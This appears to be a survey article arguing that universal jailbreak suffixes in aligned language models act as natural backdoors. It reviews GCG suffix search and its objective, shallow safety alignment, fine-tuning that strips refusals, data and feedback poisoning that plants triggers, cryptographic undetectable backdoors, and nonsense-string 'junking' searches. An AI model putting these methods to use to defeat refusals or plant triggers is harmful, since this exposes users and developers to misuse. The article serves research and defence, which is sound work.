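# Jailbreaks as Natural Backdoors: What Planted Universal Triggers Show About Aligned Language Models

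## Jailbreaks, backdoors and triggers

A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model do something its developers trained it to refuse. A backdoor is a weakness that someone deliberately builds into a model so that a secret signal, called the trigger, later switches on behaviour the model does not otherwise show. Researchers mostly study the two separately. A jailbreaker has to search a finished model for an input that works, whereas someone who planted a backdoor already knows the trigger. In use, though, the two can look the same, because in both cases someone can add a string of characters to a harmful request and get an answer from a model that would otherwise have refused. This similarity is behind the idea that jailbreaks are natural backdoors, meaning backdoors that nobody planted.

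### How a model comes to refuse

Developers first pre-train a large language model on a huge body of text, much of it from the internet. The model learns to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. In the process it picks up grammar and general knowledge, but also things its developers would rather keep from users. One example, from *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024), is instructions for explosive devices.

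Refusal comes afterwards, from a stage that the field calls alignment. The standard technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, break into four steps. Developers first train the model on sample conversations, so that it answers questions instead of merely continuing text. Then people look at pairs of answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, for instance the less harmful one. These choices go into training a second model, the reward model, which reads a prompt $p$ and an answer $x$ and returns a number $r(p, x)$. Training pushes that number to agree with the human choice:

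$$r(p, x_{\text{chosen}}) > r(p, x_{\text{rejected}})$$

In the last step, the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model towards answers that score well. Some developers skip the reward model and train directly on the human choices, which is called direct preference optimisation. Both methods produce an aligned model, which will explain how to build a birdhouse but not how to build a bomb.

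Human preference data covers far less than the pre-training text. Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues (2025) note in *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* that no preference dataset could feasibly cover everything in a model's pre-training text. Developers have to hope that the habit of refusing generalises to whatever the dataset misses.

### Why the harmful knowledge remains

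Alignment changes what a model tends to say. There is good evidence that it does much less to what the model could say, and the best-known measurements come from Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They took 330 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer, and ran every answer through an aligned model and through its base model, meaning the same model before alignment. At each position $k$ they compared the two models' predictions for the next token, given the request $x$ and the harmful answer so far, $y_{<k}$:

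$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence between two predictions is zero when they are identical and grows as they differ more. The divergence between the aligned and base models was high over the first few tokens and much lower after that. So once a harmful answer has begun, the aligned model continues it much as the base model would.

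Two further tests support the same conclusion. The base version of Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, with GPT-4 as the judge. When Qi and colleagues forced its answers to open with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%, even though that model had no safety training. They also fine-tuned the aligned version on 100 harmful examples. After six updates to its weights (the numbers adjusted during training), its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9%. Six updates are very few for teaching a model what to say across eleven categories of harm. It seems more likely that the model already had this knowledge and the updates stopped it from refusing.

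Safety training may mainly affect the first few words of a response for several reasons. Qi and colleagues point out that people who write sample refusals refuse from the first word, rather than beginning a harmful answer and then stopping. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learnt to open with an apology almost never produces a harmful opening, so training almost never penalises what would follow one. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) adds a reason that applies even when the training text contains full-length refusals. After "I cannot", the rest of a refusal is easy to predict, so the model learns little from the later tokens.

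Alignment is shallow because of particular training methods, and it can be made deeper. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a method that suppressed unsafe answers 2.7 times as strongly as standard direct preference optimisation between the 20th and the 100th token. Still, *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) treats shallow alignment as normal in current models. Stronger suppression also would not by itself show that the knowledge behind those answers had gone. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) cites theoretical work according to which further fine-tuning pulls aligned models back towards their pre-trained behaviour.

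### Two ways in

The glossary of machine learning attacks from the US standards agency NIST (2025) distinguishes jailbreaks from poisoning in the usual way. A jailbreak is a prompting attack meant to get around restrictions on a model's output. The attacker chooses only the prompt and doesn't change the training data or the weights. Poisoning interferes with training, most often by altering part of the training data. The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker altered.

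Some poisoning makes a model worse in general, while other poisoning creates a backdoor. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes backdoor poisoning as causing bad behaviour only under very specific conditions, such as when the prompt contains a certain phrase, so ordinary testing can miss it. That phrase is called the trigger. The trigger is usually a string in a language model, but in an image classifier it might be a small white square in the picture.

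Souly and colleagues trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and planted a trigger phrase that made them produce gibberish. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough, but 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Subtler goals than gibberish may require a different number of documents, but the result suggests that planting a trigger is practical for an attacker who can get a few hundred pages into a web-scale dataset. Rando and Tramèr planted a more ambitious trigger by corrupting human feedback. It switches off refusal in general, and they called the result a universal jailbreak backdoor.

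| | Jailbreak | Planted backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| When the weakness arises | In ordinary training; someone finds the input that exploits it afterwards | When an attacker tampers with the data, the training or the weights |
| Who causes it | Nobody on purpose | The attacker |
| Who knows the trigger | Nobody, until a search turns one up | The attacker, from the start |
| Is there ground truth? | No: nobody can say which strings a search ought to have found | Yes: researchers who planted the string can check a search against it |

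### The search for a string

People wrote the early jailbreaks by hand, often as stories or role-plays. In July 2023, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced an automatic method called greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which became the standard one. GCG is a form of gradient-guided suffix search. It leaves the harmful request unchanged and looks for a string to add at the end.

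Take a set of harmful requests $q_1, q_2, \dots$ and write for each an opening $y_i$ that a compliant answer might have, along the lines of "Sure, here is how to" followed by the request itself. The search looks for the one string $t$ that makes all these openings as likely as possible:

$$\max_t \; \sum_i \log p(y_i \mid q_i + t)$$

Here $p(y_i \mid q_i + t)$ is the probability that the model begins its answer with $y_i$, given the request with $t$ attached. If the sum includes only one request, the search fits the string to that request, but if it includes many, a string must help with most of them to score well. Because tokens are discrete, the search changes the string by swapping tokens. It uses the model's gradients to estimate which swaps would improve the score, then tries those. The resulting strings are usually nonsense to a human reader.

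Although the attacker wants a harmful answer, Zou and colleagues optimised only for an affirmative opening. They gave two reasons for not maximising the probability of one complete harmful answer instead. A request has many possible answers, and the one the attacker writes down may be unlikely for that model. A full answer also fits only one request, whereas anyone can write an opening for any request by formula. They assumed that a model which has begun to comply will go on complying. Measurements by Qi and colleagues a year later explain why this works, showing that safety training mostly affects the opening of a response. The opening should also repeat the request, because a string that asked for a joke instead would also get a "Sure".

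An affirmative opening is an imperfect stand-in for a harmful answer. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, recorded answers that agree to help and then refuse in the next sentence. *ECHO* (2026) likewise found that a search scored on affirmative openings often produces the opening without a harmful answer after it. *AnchorRep* (2026) reports the opposite mismatch in a test of 15 strings, each made for one request and tried on other requests to the open model Mistral-7B. Strings that had scored badly in the search worked 71.3% of the time, against 46.3% for those that had scored well. The sample is small, but a poor score evidently does not make a string harmless. Ben-Tov and colleagues also found that many suffixes raised the success rate even when the affirmative opening was already in place, so these strings do more than produce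 that opening.

### What counts as success

The usual measure of an attack is its attack success rate, the share of test requests on which it produces the forbidden behaviour. For $N$ requests, a model $M$ and a string $t$,

$$\text{ASR}(t) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} J\big(q_i, M(q_i + t)\big)$$

where $J$ is a judge that returns 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for any other. A good deal hangs on $J$. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) followed Zou and colleagues in using a list of phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "As an AI", and counted every answer without one of them as a success. Under that rule a page of nonsense is a successful jailbreak. Later work mostly hands the job to another model: GPT-4 for Qi and colleagues, and for Ben-Tov and colleagues a trained classifier that grades answers from 0 to 1, with success starting at 0.65. Rates from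 different papers are therefore hard to compare.

Even with a good judge, an attack's success rate can be misleading if the model already gives harmful answers without the attack. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, found that Koala-7B, an open chat model, gave harmful answers to about 20% of requests across five benchmarks with no attack, so they report the success rate with the trigger string minus the rate without it. For planted backdoors, Souly and colleagues also check precision by measuring near-trigger accuracy, which is how often the model behaves normally when given a string that resembles the trigger but isn't the trigger.

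### Three meanings of "universal"

The word "universal" comes from image recognition. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) showed that one faint pattern, added to almost any photograph, makes a neural network misclassify it. The same pattern often worked on other networks too, and the paper calls such patterns "doubly universal". The word has since been used for both properties, working across inputs and working across networks, and later for a third.

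A jailbreak string is universal across requests if it works on any request, though in practice this is a matter of degree. Zou and colleagues fitted one string to 25 harmful requests and tried it on 100 new ones. It worked on 98% of them with the open model Vicuna-7B and on 84% with Llama-2-7B-Chat. The method does not always work this well. Meade and colleagues ran it with a different judge on the larger Llama-2-13B-Chat, where three strings made for that model raised the success rate by only 4 percentage points on average. Ben-Tov and colleagues made 1,200 strings for the small model Gemma2-2B and tested them on 741 requests. Although each string was fitted to a single request, most worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20 to 60%.

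When a jailbreak string works across models, researchers also call this transfer. Zou and colleagues fitted strings to open models and tried them on commercial ones. At least one of several strings worked on 86.6% of requests to GPT-3.5, 46.9% to GPT-4 and 2.1% to Claude 2. On its own, the string fitted to the widest set of open models worked on 47.4% of requests to GPT-3.5. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but found no consistent transfer across 13 open models. Strings made for the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat model failed on the 13-billion-parameter version, and vice versa. These failures to transfer matter less for a comparison with backdoors than it may seem, since nobody expects a planted trigger to work in a model whose training the attacker did not tamper with.

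A backdoor can be called universal because it lets the attacker choose **any behaviour**. An ordinary backdoor in an image classifier sends every triggered picture to one class that the attacker fixed in advance. *Universal Backdoor Attacks* (Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) describes one that can send any picture to any of 1,000 classes, using a separate trigger pattern for each class, with 0.15% of the training data poisoned. *IU* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) still uses "universal backdoor" in this sense. The closest equivalent in a language model would be the power to dictate the exact words of the output. Zou and colleagues also tested this, running a new search for each target sentence, and succeeded on 88% of the sentences with Vicuna-7B and 57% with Llama-2-7B-Chat. A string that switches off refusal does not give this control, because the request determines what the model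 writes.

The comparison between jailbreaks and backdoors depends on universal triggers, which here means single strings that work on nearly any request to one particular model. Rando and Tramèr planted such strings. Zou and colleagues found them in models that, as far as anyone knows, no attacker had poisoned, and their optimization objective does not depend on how a model acquired its weakness.

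Under NIST's glossary, a string found in a model nobody tampered with would not count as a backdoor trigger, because the glossary defines a backdoor's trigger as something that works in a model "subject to a backdoor poisoning attack". Researchers use the word more loosely. Meade and colleagues, for example, call their strings triggers throughout, though nobody planted them. The glossary's definition only settles how to use the word, so it remains an open question whether a single string that can switch off refusal in an untampered model is the same kind of thing as a planted trigger.

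## Backdoors in models that nobody poisoned

Under NIST's definition, a backdoor needs an attacker who tampered with the training. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, instead define a backdoor by what a trigger does to a model, so their definition covers both planted and natural triggers. They searched 56 ordinary models downloaded from the internet and found natural triggers in every one. Nearly all were classifiers, which sort an input into one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat" or "positive review". Each input to a classifier has a right answer, so it is easy to tell when a trigger has made the model err.

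The idea comes from software security. Dishonest developers plant some security holes in programs, but many come from ordinary mistakes. Analysts call both vulnerabilities because an intruder can exploit either. Tao and colleagues apply the same reasoning to neural networks. If a fixed change to the input gives an attacker control of the output, the victim is equally exposed whether or not anyone trained the model to respond that way.

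Tao and colleagues liken finding a trigger to finding the faulty statement in a program, but a trigger is an input, so finding one is closer to finding an exploit. A trigger shows that the model has a weakness, but not which weights are responsible.

### Four properties of a backdoor

Let $f$ be the model, $x$ an input and $y$ its correct class. The trigger is a function $g$ that turns $x$ into an altered input $g(x)$, for example by pasting a small square onto a picture or inserting a word into a review. The loss $L$ measures how far the model's answer is from a given class, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many inputs.

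First, the model has to work well on ordinary inputs, so its average loss must stay below a small threshold $\eta$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(f(x),\, y)\big] \le \eta$$

This excludes models that make so many mistakes that an attacker would hardly need a trigger.

Second, the trigger has to make the model give the wrong answer that the attacker wants. Third, one trigger has to do this for most inputs. A single formula covers both properties:

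$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_v)}\big[L(f(g(x)),\, y_t)\big] \le \tau$$

Here $y_v$ is the true class of the inputs under attack, $y_t$ is the class the attacker wants the model to output instead, and $\tau$ is another small threshold. Because $g$ is the same for every input in the average, a trigger that works on only a few inputs fails the test. In a universal attack, the average covers inputs of every class.

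Fourth, a person's reading of the input must not change. If $f_{\text{human}}$ gives the class that a person would choose, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[L(f_{\text{human}}(g(x)),\, f_{\text{human}}(x))\big] \le \gamma$$

for a small $\gamma$. People may well notice the trigger. A stop sign with a sticker on it looks different, but it is still a stop sign. Without this condition, an attacker could swap a photograph of a cat for one of a dog and call the result a backdoor.

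Nobody can write down $f_{\text{human}}$, so for their experiments Tao and colleagues replaced the fourth condition with a limit on distance:

$$\Phi\big(h(g(x)),\, h(x)\big) \le \beta$$

The function $h$ converts the input into a form in which the distance $\Phi$ is meaningful. For a patch, the distance is the number of changed pixels. A colour filter changes nearly every pixel, so for filters the distance compares measurements of the picture's style.

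### The search

Tao and colleagues took 20 kinds of planted backdoor from the research literature and looked for a natural counterpart to each. They studied 56 models: 40 image classifiers, 14 text classifiers and two models that analyse compiled programs. Half of the image classifiers worked on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and half on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes.

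For each kind of trigger they chose a target class and let an optimiser adjust the trigger while the model stayed fixed:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[L(f(g_\theta(x)),\, y_t) + \lambda R(\theta)\big]$$

The symbol $\theta$ stands for the trigger's adjustable properties, such as its shape and colours. The penalty $R$ rises steeply as the trigger approaches the size limit, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight. Most searches used only 100 pictures for a CIFAR-10 model or 300 for an ImageNet model. Tao and colleagues then measured success on the whole test set and accepted a natural trigger only if it was no larger than its planted counterpart.

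They first tried the method on models with planted triggers. Most of the triggers it produced resembled the planted ones. For two kinds of attack, the triggers looked quite different from the planted ones but still worked, with success rates as high as 100%.

The searches found 315 natural backdoors in the untampered models. Three existing scanners, designed to detect planted triggers, found 24, 53 and 65, all of them patches. The total is a count of successful searches and depends on how many target classes and kinds of trigger the researchers tried, so it does not estimate how many weaknesses the models have.

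The best-known example is a patch for VGG16, an ImageNet classifier. The patch covered 0.9% of the picture, about 22 by 22 pixels, and made the model predict the target class for 93.82% of 50,000 test pictures. Tao and colleagues compare it with a patch planted in a different model, which covered 4.6% of the picture, and conclude that the natural trigger is easier to exploit because it is less conspicuous. But the sizes are hardly comparable, because the search pushed the natural patch to be small, while the attacker who planted the other one simply picked a size.

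Text classifiers had similar weaknesses. In a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, adding the single word "tomatoes" flipped the verdict on 90% of test reviews. All 14 text classifiers had a trigger of at most ten words that worked more than 80% of the time. In the two program-analysis models, five added instructions also worked more than 80% of the time. *PELICAN*, a separate study of such models by Zhang, Tao and colleagues, also found triggers that nobody had planted.

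Some of the 315 backdoors are less convincing. Composite triggers, which replace half of the picture with part of another image, worked on an average of 99.95% of test pictures across the CIFAR-10 models. Tao and colleagues call this unsurprising. A person who sees half an aeroplane and half a car might not answer "car" either, so composites can pass the distance test without having the fourth property, which the test is meant to indicate.

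One planted attack, which bends the lines in a picture very slightly, had no effective natural counterpart. The best natural versions worked on only 31.5% of pictures on average. Tao and colleagues suggest that such distortions do not occur in real photographs. If so, someone who controls a model's training can teach it to react to signals it would never learn from ordinary data.

Planted triggers can also be much more reliable than natural ones. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Securing Code Understanding*, compared the two kinds in language models that check program code for defects. Planted triggers worked nearly every time, while natural triggers in three clean models had average success rates of 38%, 6% and 68%.

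### Where natural triggers come from

Tao and colleagues considered the training data, the architecture (the layout of the network) and the training procedure as possible causes, and attributed the backdoors mostly to the data. Their main evidence comes from eight CIFAR-10 models with different architectures. They fitted triggers to three of the models together and tried them on the other five. Most still worked on over 70% of test pictures, and the weaker results were around 50%, compared with 10% for guessing. When they retrained one model from scratch with different settings, the old triggers mostly kept working. Smaller training batches weakened them by around 20%, but they still worked about half the time.

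Tao, Cheng and colleagues (2024) added two experiments in *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, a later version of the study. In the first, they trained three models, each on a random 80% of the same dataset. The triggers they found in all three consisted mostly of blue pixels, and a trigger from one model worked on the others between 81% and 96% of the time. Any two of these training sets would share most of their pictures, so we would expect the models to have similar weaknesses.

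Architecture mattered more in the second experiment. Triggers from ResNet-50, an older type of image network, rarely worked on a vision transformer, a newer type. But one trigger from the transformer worked on 80.4% of pictures with the transformer and on 72.4% with ResNet-50. That trigger had visible features of the target class, whereas a ResNet-50 trigger looked like random pixels. Some natural triggers seem to exploit what any model would learn about a class from the data, while others seem to depend on the type of network.

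None of these experiments tested whether changing the data would remove the triggers. The later version accordingly softens the description of the dataset from "an important root cause" to "an important factor".

Chen and colleagues come closer to a causal test, using models that rank pieces of code against a search query. They looked for tokens that appeared unusually often alongside a target word in the training data, and every trigger they examined contained at least one. One five-token trigger for the target word "file", for example, included "filename". Code with the full trigger ranked on average 31% of the way down the search results. Removing "filename" moved it down to 41%, while removing any other token generally made little difference.

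A skewed dataset does not fully explain why the triggers work. Chen and colleagues built triggers from just the five most skewed tokens, but these did only slightly better than random ones. They still needed the optimiser to find a combination that worked.

### Removing them

Tools made for planted backdoors mostly failed on natural ones. Fine-pruning deletes neurons that stay quiet on clean inputs, since a planted trigger might depend on them. Natural patches worked just as well after pruning. STRIP blends a suspicious image with many clean ones and checks whether the model's answer stays unusually constant. It protected well against universal natural patches in only 3 of 20 ImageNet models. According to Tao and colleagues, natural triggers use the same features the model relies on for ordinary inputs, so these tools have nothing abnormal to detect.

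Chen and colleagues' observations of one code model fit this explanation. In the model's deeper layers, inputs with a planted trigger formed their own cluster, while in a clean version of the model, inputs with a natural trigger stayed mixed in with normal ones.

Retraining worked better. Tao and colleagues generated new triggers during training and taught the model to classify the altered pictures correctly. They retrained one version with patches and another with style changes, then measured how vulnerable each was to several kinds of natural trigger.

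| | Original model | Retrained with patches | Retrained with style changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | 94.99% | 26.93% | 82.12% |
| Patch that varies with the picture | 75.36% | 11.48% | 52.86% |
| Half of another image (composite) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Colour filter | 47.56% | 35.93% | 0% |
| Generated style, such as sunrise light | 89.87% | 73.28% | 35.83% |
| *Accuracy on clean pictures* | 93.07% | 91.04% | 92.02% |

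Retraining helps mostly against triggers similar to the ones it includes, so a defender would have to know which kinds to include. The 2022 version of the study concludes that this method can remove the backdoors it covers. In the 2024 version, Tao and colleagues say only that it might do so "to some extent", which fits the figures better.

### Adversarial examples and universal perturbations

Researchers had known for years that small changes to an input can fool a classifier, and they call the altered input an adversarial example. The attacker usually works out a new change for each input and keeps it too faint for people to notice. A natural backdoor applies the same change to different inputs, and the change may be visible.

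Adversarial training, in which developers train a model on adversarial examples, is among the best protections against such examples, but it did not reliably stop natural backdoors. Tao and colleagues tested five ImageNet models trained this way, at increasing strengths. At the lower strengths, natural patches still worked more than 70% of the time. Only the strongest setting forced the patch above the size limit, and that model classified 56.13% of clean pictures correctly, compared with 75.80% for a normal model.

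Universal adversarial perturbations are more similar to natural backdoors, since a single faint pattern works on almost any picture. Tao and colleagues point to two differences. A standard universal perturbation can cause any wrong answer, whereas a natural backdoor leads to a class the attacker chose. The perturbation also has a limit on how much each pixel may change, while a patch can change a few pixels by any amount. In the 2024 version, Tao and colleagues tried a method that certifies a model's answers against universal perturbations. Its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 41%, which fell to zero when the pictures carried a natural patch.

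These are differences of scope. A universal perturbation aimed at a chosen class would satisfy Tao and colleagues' definition, and one of their groups of triggers caps pixel changes in the same way.

Chen and colleagues instead separate the two by origin. In their view, an attacker optimises a universal perturbation to exploit a model's sensitivity, whereas a natural trigger reflects a pattern the model learned from its data. But they found their own natural triggers with an optimisation method built on GCG, the same search that produces jailbreak strings. Researchers cannot tell the origin of such a string from the string alone, so they need further evidence, like the experiment with "filename", to connect it to the training data.

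### The case for a difference in kind

The most serious challenge to treating planted and natural weaknesses as one thing comes from cryptography. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm delivers a model that performs well in tests, but secretly keeps a key. With it, the firm can slightly alter any application so that the model approves it. More formally, the firm produces a classifier $\tilde h$, with outputs $+1$ and $-1$, and a key $k$. A second procedure uses $k$ to turn any input $x$ into a nearby input $x'$ for which

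$$\tilde h(x') = -\tilde h(x)$$

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a firm can hide such a backdoor from every efficient test. They argue, for four reasons, that it differs in kind from the adversarial examples that arise naturally in training. They wrote before Tao and colleagues and were not considering natural backdoors, but their argument applies to those too.

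Good enough training would remove a model's natural weaknesses but not planted ones. Suppose someone invents a training method whose models have no adversarial examples. A dishonest firm could still deliver a model that looks exactly like a product of this method but in which a small change to any input flips the answer. This is hypothetical for now, since adversarial training falls well short of eliminating adversarial examples.

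**A planted backdoor can need a secret key.** Anyone with access to a model can search it for natural adversarial examples. Goldwasser and colleagues use digital signatures to stop outsiders from using a planted backdoor. Only the holder of a private key can sign a message, but anyone can check the signature. The firm planting the backdoor adds a routine to the model that treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the routine overrides the model's answer. Otherwise the model behaves normally. Each message needs its own signature, so an outsider could study many triggered inputs and still be unable to make a new one. Someone who inspects the network might notice the routine but could not activate it without the key.

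A trigger that works on every input can't be protected in this way. Goldwasser and colleagues have a second construction that is much closer to such a trigger. It applies to certain simple networks whose first layer is random, and it is undetectable even to someone who has all the weights and the training data. To use it, the firm adds the same key to every input:

$$x' = x + k$$

Anyone who sees a single altered input alongside the original can get the key by subtracting the original from the altered input.

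Triggers planted by poisoning usually have even less protection. Goldwasser and colleagues expect existing defences to expose backdoors planted through the training data, and Tao and colleagues used search to recover close approximations of many planted triggers. So most planted backdoors lack the cryptographic secrecy that some can have.

**Checking the data and the algorithm cannot rule out a planted backdoor.** The bank could demand proof that the firm ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data. In the second construction, the firm does run that algorithm on that data, but plants a backdoor by tampering only with the random numbers that set the first layer. Tao and colleagues call a backdoor natural when the data and the training procedure are clean. They took their models from reputable public sources and assumed that nobody had interfered. That assumption is reasonable, but no inspection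 of the data or the algorithm could confirm it.

**The change can be much smaller.** Let $d$ be the number of values that make up an input. Earlier mathematical work showed that a random input typically lies within a distance of about $\sqrt{d}$ of the point where a classifier changes its answer. In the second construction, a change of about $d^{\varepsilon}$ is enough, where $\varepsilon$ can be any small positive number. Leaving constant factors aside, for $\varepsilon = 0.1$:

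| $d$ | $\sqrt{d}$ | $d^{0.1}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | about 2.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | about 4 |

The gap widens as the input grows. But $\sqrt{d}$ is an upper limit on the typical distance, so many inputs may have natural adversarial examples much closer by. The advantage is also specific to this construction. In the example Tao and colleagues show, the planted patch changed more pixels than the natural one, about 2,300 out of 50,176 compared with about 480. Both patches were larger than $\sqrt{d}$, which is 224 for an input of that size.

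### What is left of the common definition

The kind of backdoor Goldwasser and colleagues describe has all four properties in Tao and colleagues' definition. The model works well, and one procedure flips the answer to any input through a small change. But the definition requires that a trigger "can be found" without specifying by whom, so it misses an important difference. Tao and colleagues found theirs with a few hundred pictures and some computing time, whereas only the holder of the key can use a backdoor based on signatures.

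The definition is too broad in another way, because $g$ can be any function. The usual method for making adversarial examples is a function that takes an input, computes a change for it and returns the changed input. If that function counts as a trigger, ordinary adversarial examples are backdoors too, and the third property no longer excludes them. Tao and colleagues' variable patches are close to this case, because a network computes a different pattern for each picture.

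The problem disappears if a trigger has to be the same patch or the same words every time. The definition then covers what planted and natural backdoors share, which is a fixed addition that makes a model give an attacker's chosen answer to nearly any input. Anyone who learns of the addition can use it, whether or not somebody planted it. Its origin matters more to a defender, because the tools that catch planted triggers often missed the natural ones.

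## The argument that jailbreaks are natural backdoors

If a trigger is a fixed addition that works on nearly any input, a universal jailbreak suffix is an obvious candidate for a natural backdoor. The argument for calling it one has four premises:

1. What makes something a backdoor is what its trigger does, not who put it there.
2. Aligned models that nobody poisoned respond to strings that switch off refusal.
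3. Some of these strings work across many requests.
4. The model behaves safely without them.

If these premises are true, the strings are triggers and the weaknesses they exploit are natural backdoors. This conclusion applies only to jailbreaks that fit the premises, not to jailbreaks in general.

### Whether origin matters

Most researchers define a backdoor partly by its origin. Rando and colleagues separate jailbreaks from poisoning in the same way as NIST. In *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models*, Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues (2025) say that an adversary injects a backdoor deliberately, whereas most adversarial suffixes are artefacts of training. On their account, training creates the weakness in both cases, and the main difference is intent.

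Experiments can't refute a definition, but they can show whether planted and natural triggers behave differently. They may differ in specificity. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of about 800 backdoored models, calls a backdoor specific if only the intended trigger activates it. Nobody intended a natural trigger, and a model that responds to one nonsense suffix often responds to many others. But planted backdoors often aren't specific either. In *can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a blog post about the same project, Hughes, Xing and colleagues report that many unplanted tokens also switched off refusal in their poisoned models.

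Another possible difference is how well a trigger survives small changes. Bhasin and colleagues change the capitalisation of a suspicious string or add a character such as an asterisk, then check whether the model still gives the same response. They expect planted triggers to keep working and other adversarial strings to fail. *Talking Nonsense* (Cherepanova and Zou, 2024) found that optimised nonsense prompts are fragile. (This is James Zou, not the Andy Zou who introduced GCG.) Removing or replacing one of a prompt's 20 tokens broke more than 70% of the prompts that had worked, and removing the punctuation broke 97%.

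If this pattern holds generally, a defender could use it to tell planted triggers from natural ones. It matters less to an attacker, who can copy the exact string in either case. The first premise is therefore reasonable for studying what an attacker can do with a model, but less useful for investigating whether a supplier tampered with one.

### From classifiers to chat models

Tao and colleagues wrote their definition mainly for classifiers. To apply it to a chat model $M$, let $q$ be a harmful request, $t$ the added string and $J$ a judge that returns 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. Three of their four properties then become two conditions:

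$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[J(q, M(q))\big] \le \eta \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[J(q, M(q+t))\big] \ge 1-\tau$$

The first condition means the model rarely gives harmful answers without the string. The second means it nearly always gives them with the string, and that the same string works for most requests. We also need to check that the model is useful on harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything would meet the first condition. The remaining property is that a person reads $q+t$ the same way as $q$.

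The idea of a natural backdoor is awkward to apply to a chat model because a request has no single right answer. A classifier that labels a stop sign as a speed limit sign is clearly wrong, but an answer to a harmful request can be accurate and well written and break only the developers' rules. Peláez-González and colleagues point out that some answers are both helpful and harmful, so two sensible judges could disagree about whether a string has made the model misbehave. The attacker also has less control than with a classifier, because the request determines what the model writes.

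It is also unclear what it means for a person to read the input "the same way". In the original definition, a person sorts the input into a class, such as "stop sign". With a chat model, we could ask the person what the text requests or whether the model should refuse it. A nonsense suffix changes neither answer. A role-play prompt might change the literal request from instructions to a scene in a novel, but a careful person might still say the model should refuse.

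### Harmful answers from nonsense

A jailbreak suffix normally comes after a readable harmful request. Rando and Vaiter (2026), in *On the Hardness of Junking LLMs*, removed the request and looked for nonsense strings that alone make an aligned model begin a harmful answer. (This is Marco Rando, not the Javier Rando who worked on planted triggers.) They call the task junking and the strings natural backdoors.

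For a harmful opening $y = (y_1, \dots, y_m)$, they look for the input $x$ that makes the opening most likely:

$$\min_x \; -\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log p(y_i \mid x,\, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

GCG's objective is similar, but its input includes a fixed request. In junking, the attacker can choose every input token, but those tokens must also lead the model to the right topic.

Rando and Vaiter deliberately used a crude search. It starts with a string of 100 tokens, all exclamation marks. At each position, it tries five random tokens from the vocabulary and keeps the best one only if it makes the target opening more likely. When it reaches the end of the string, it starts again from the beginning.

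This method needs the model's probabilities but not its gradients. The budget was 100,000 evaluations per target, enough to visit each position 200 times. For Llama-2, the search could try at most 3% of the vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens in any one position. Rando and Vaiter reason that if such a simple search succeeds, the strings must be fairly easy to find.

The tests used four open models and 50 harmful target openings from AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests and answers. On average, the search made the target openings very likely within about 10,000 steps. In most cases, the model's opening was almost identical to the target.

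An aligned model might produce the opening and then refuse, so Rando and Vaiter also had another model, Gemma-4-31B, score each answer from 1 to 10 for harmfulness and for how well it fitted the target. An attack counted as successful only if it scored 10 on both.

| Model | Success rate | Average evaluations needed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 52% | 49,182 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 62% | 33,536 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 64% | 38,229 |
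| Mistral-7B | 90% | 18,272 |

The number of evaluations varied widely, with standard deviations between about 28,000 and 35,000, so some targets were much easier than others.

The success rates are generous because they count a target as a success if any string from the search worked, even if the final string did not. The judge graded the answers from every step, and Rando and Vaiter kept the best one for each target. Over thousands of steps, even a judge that rarely makes mistakes has many chances to mistake a failure for a success.

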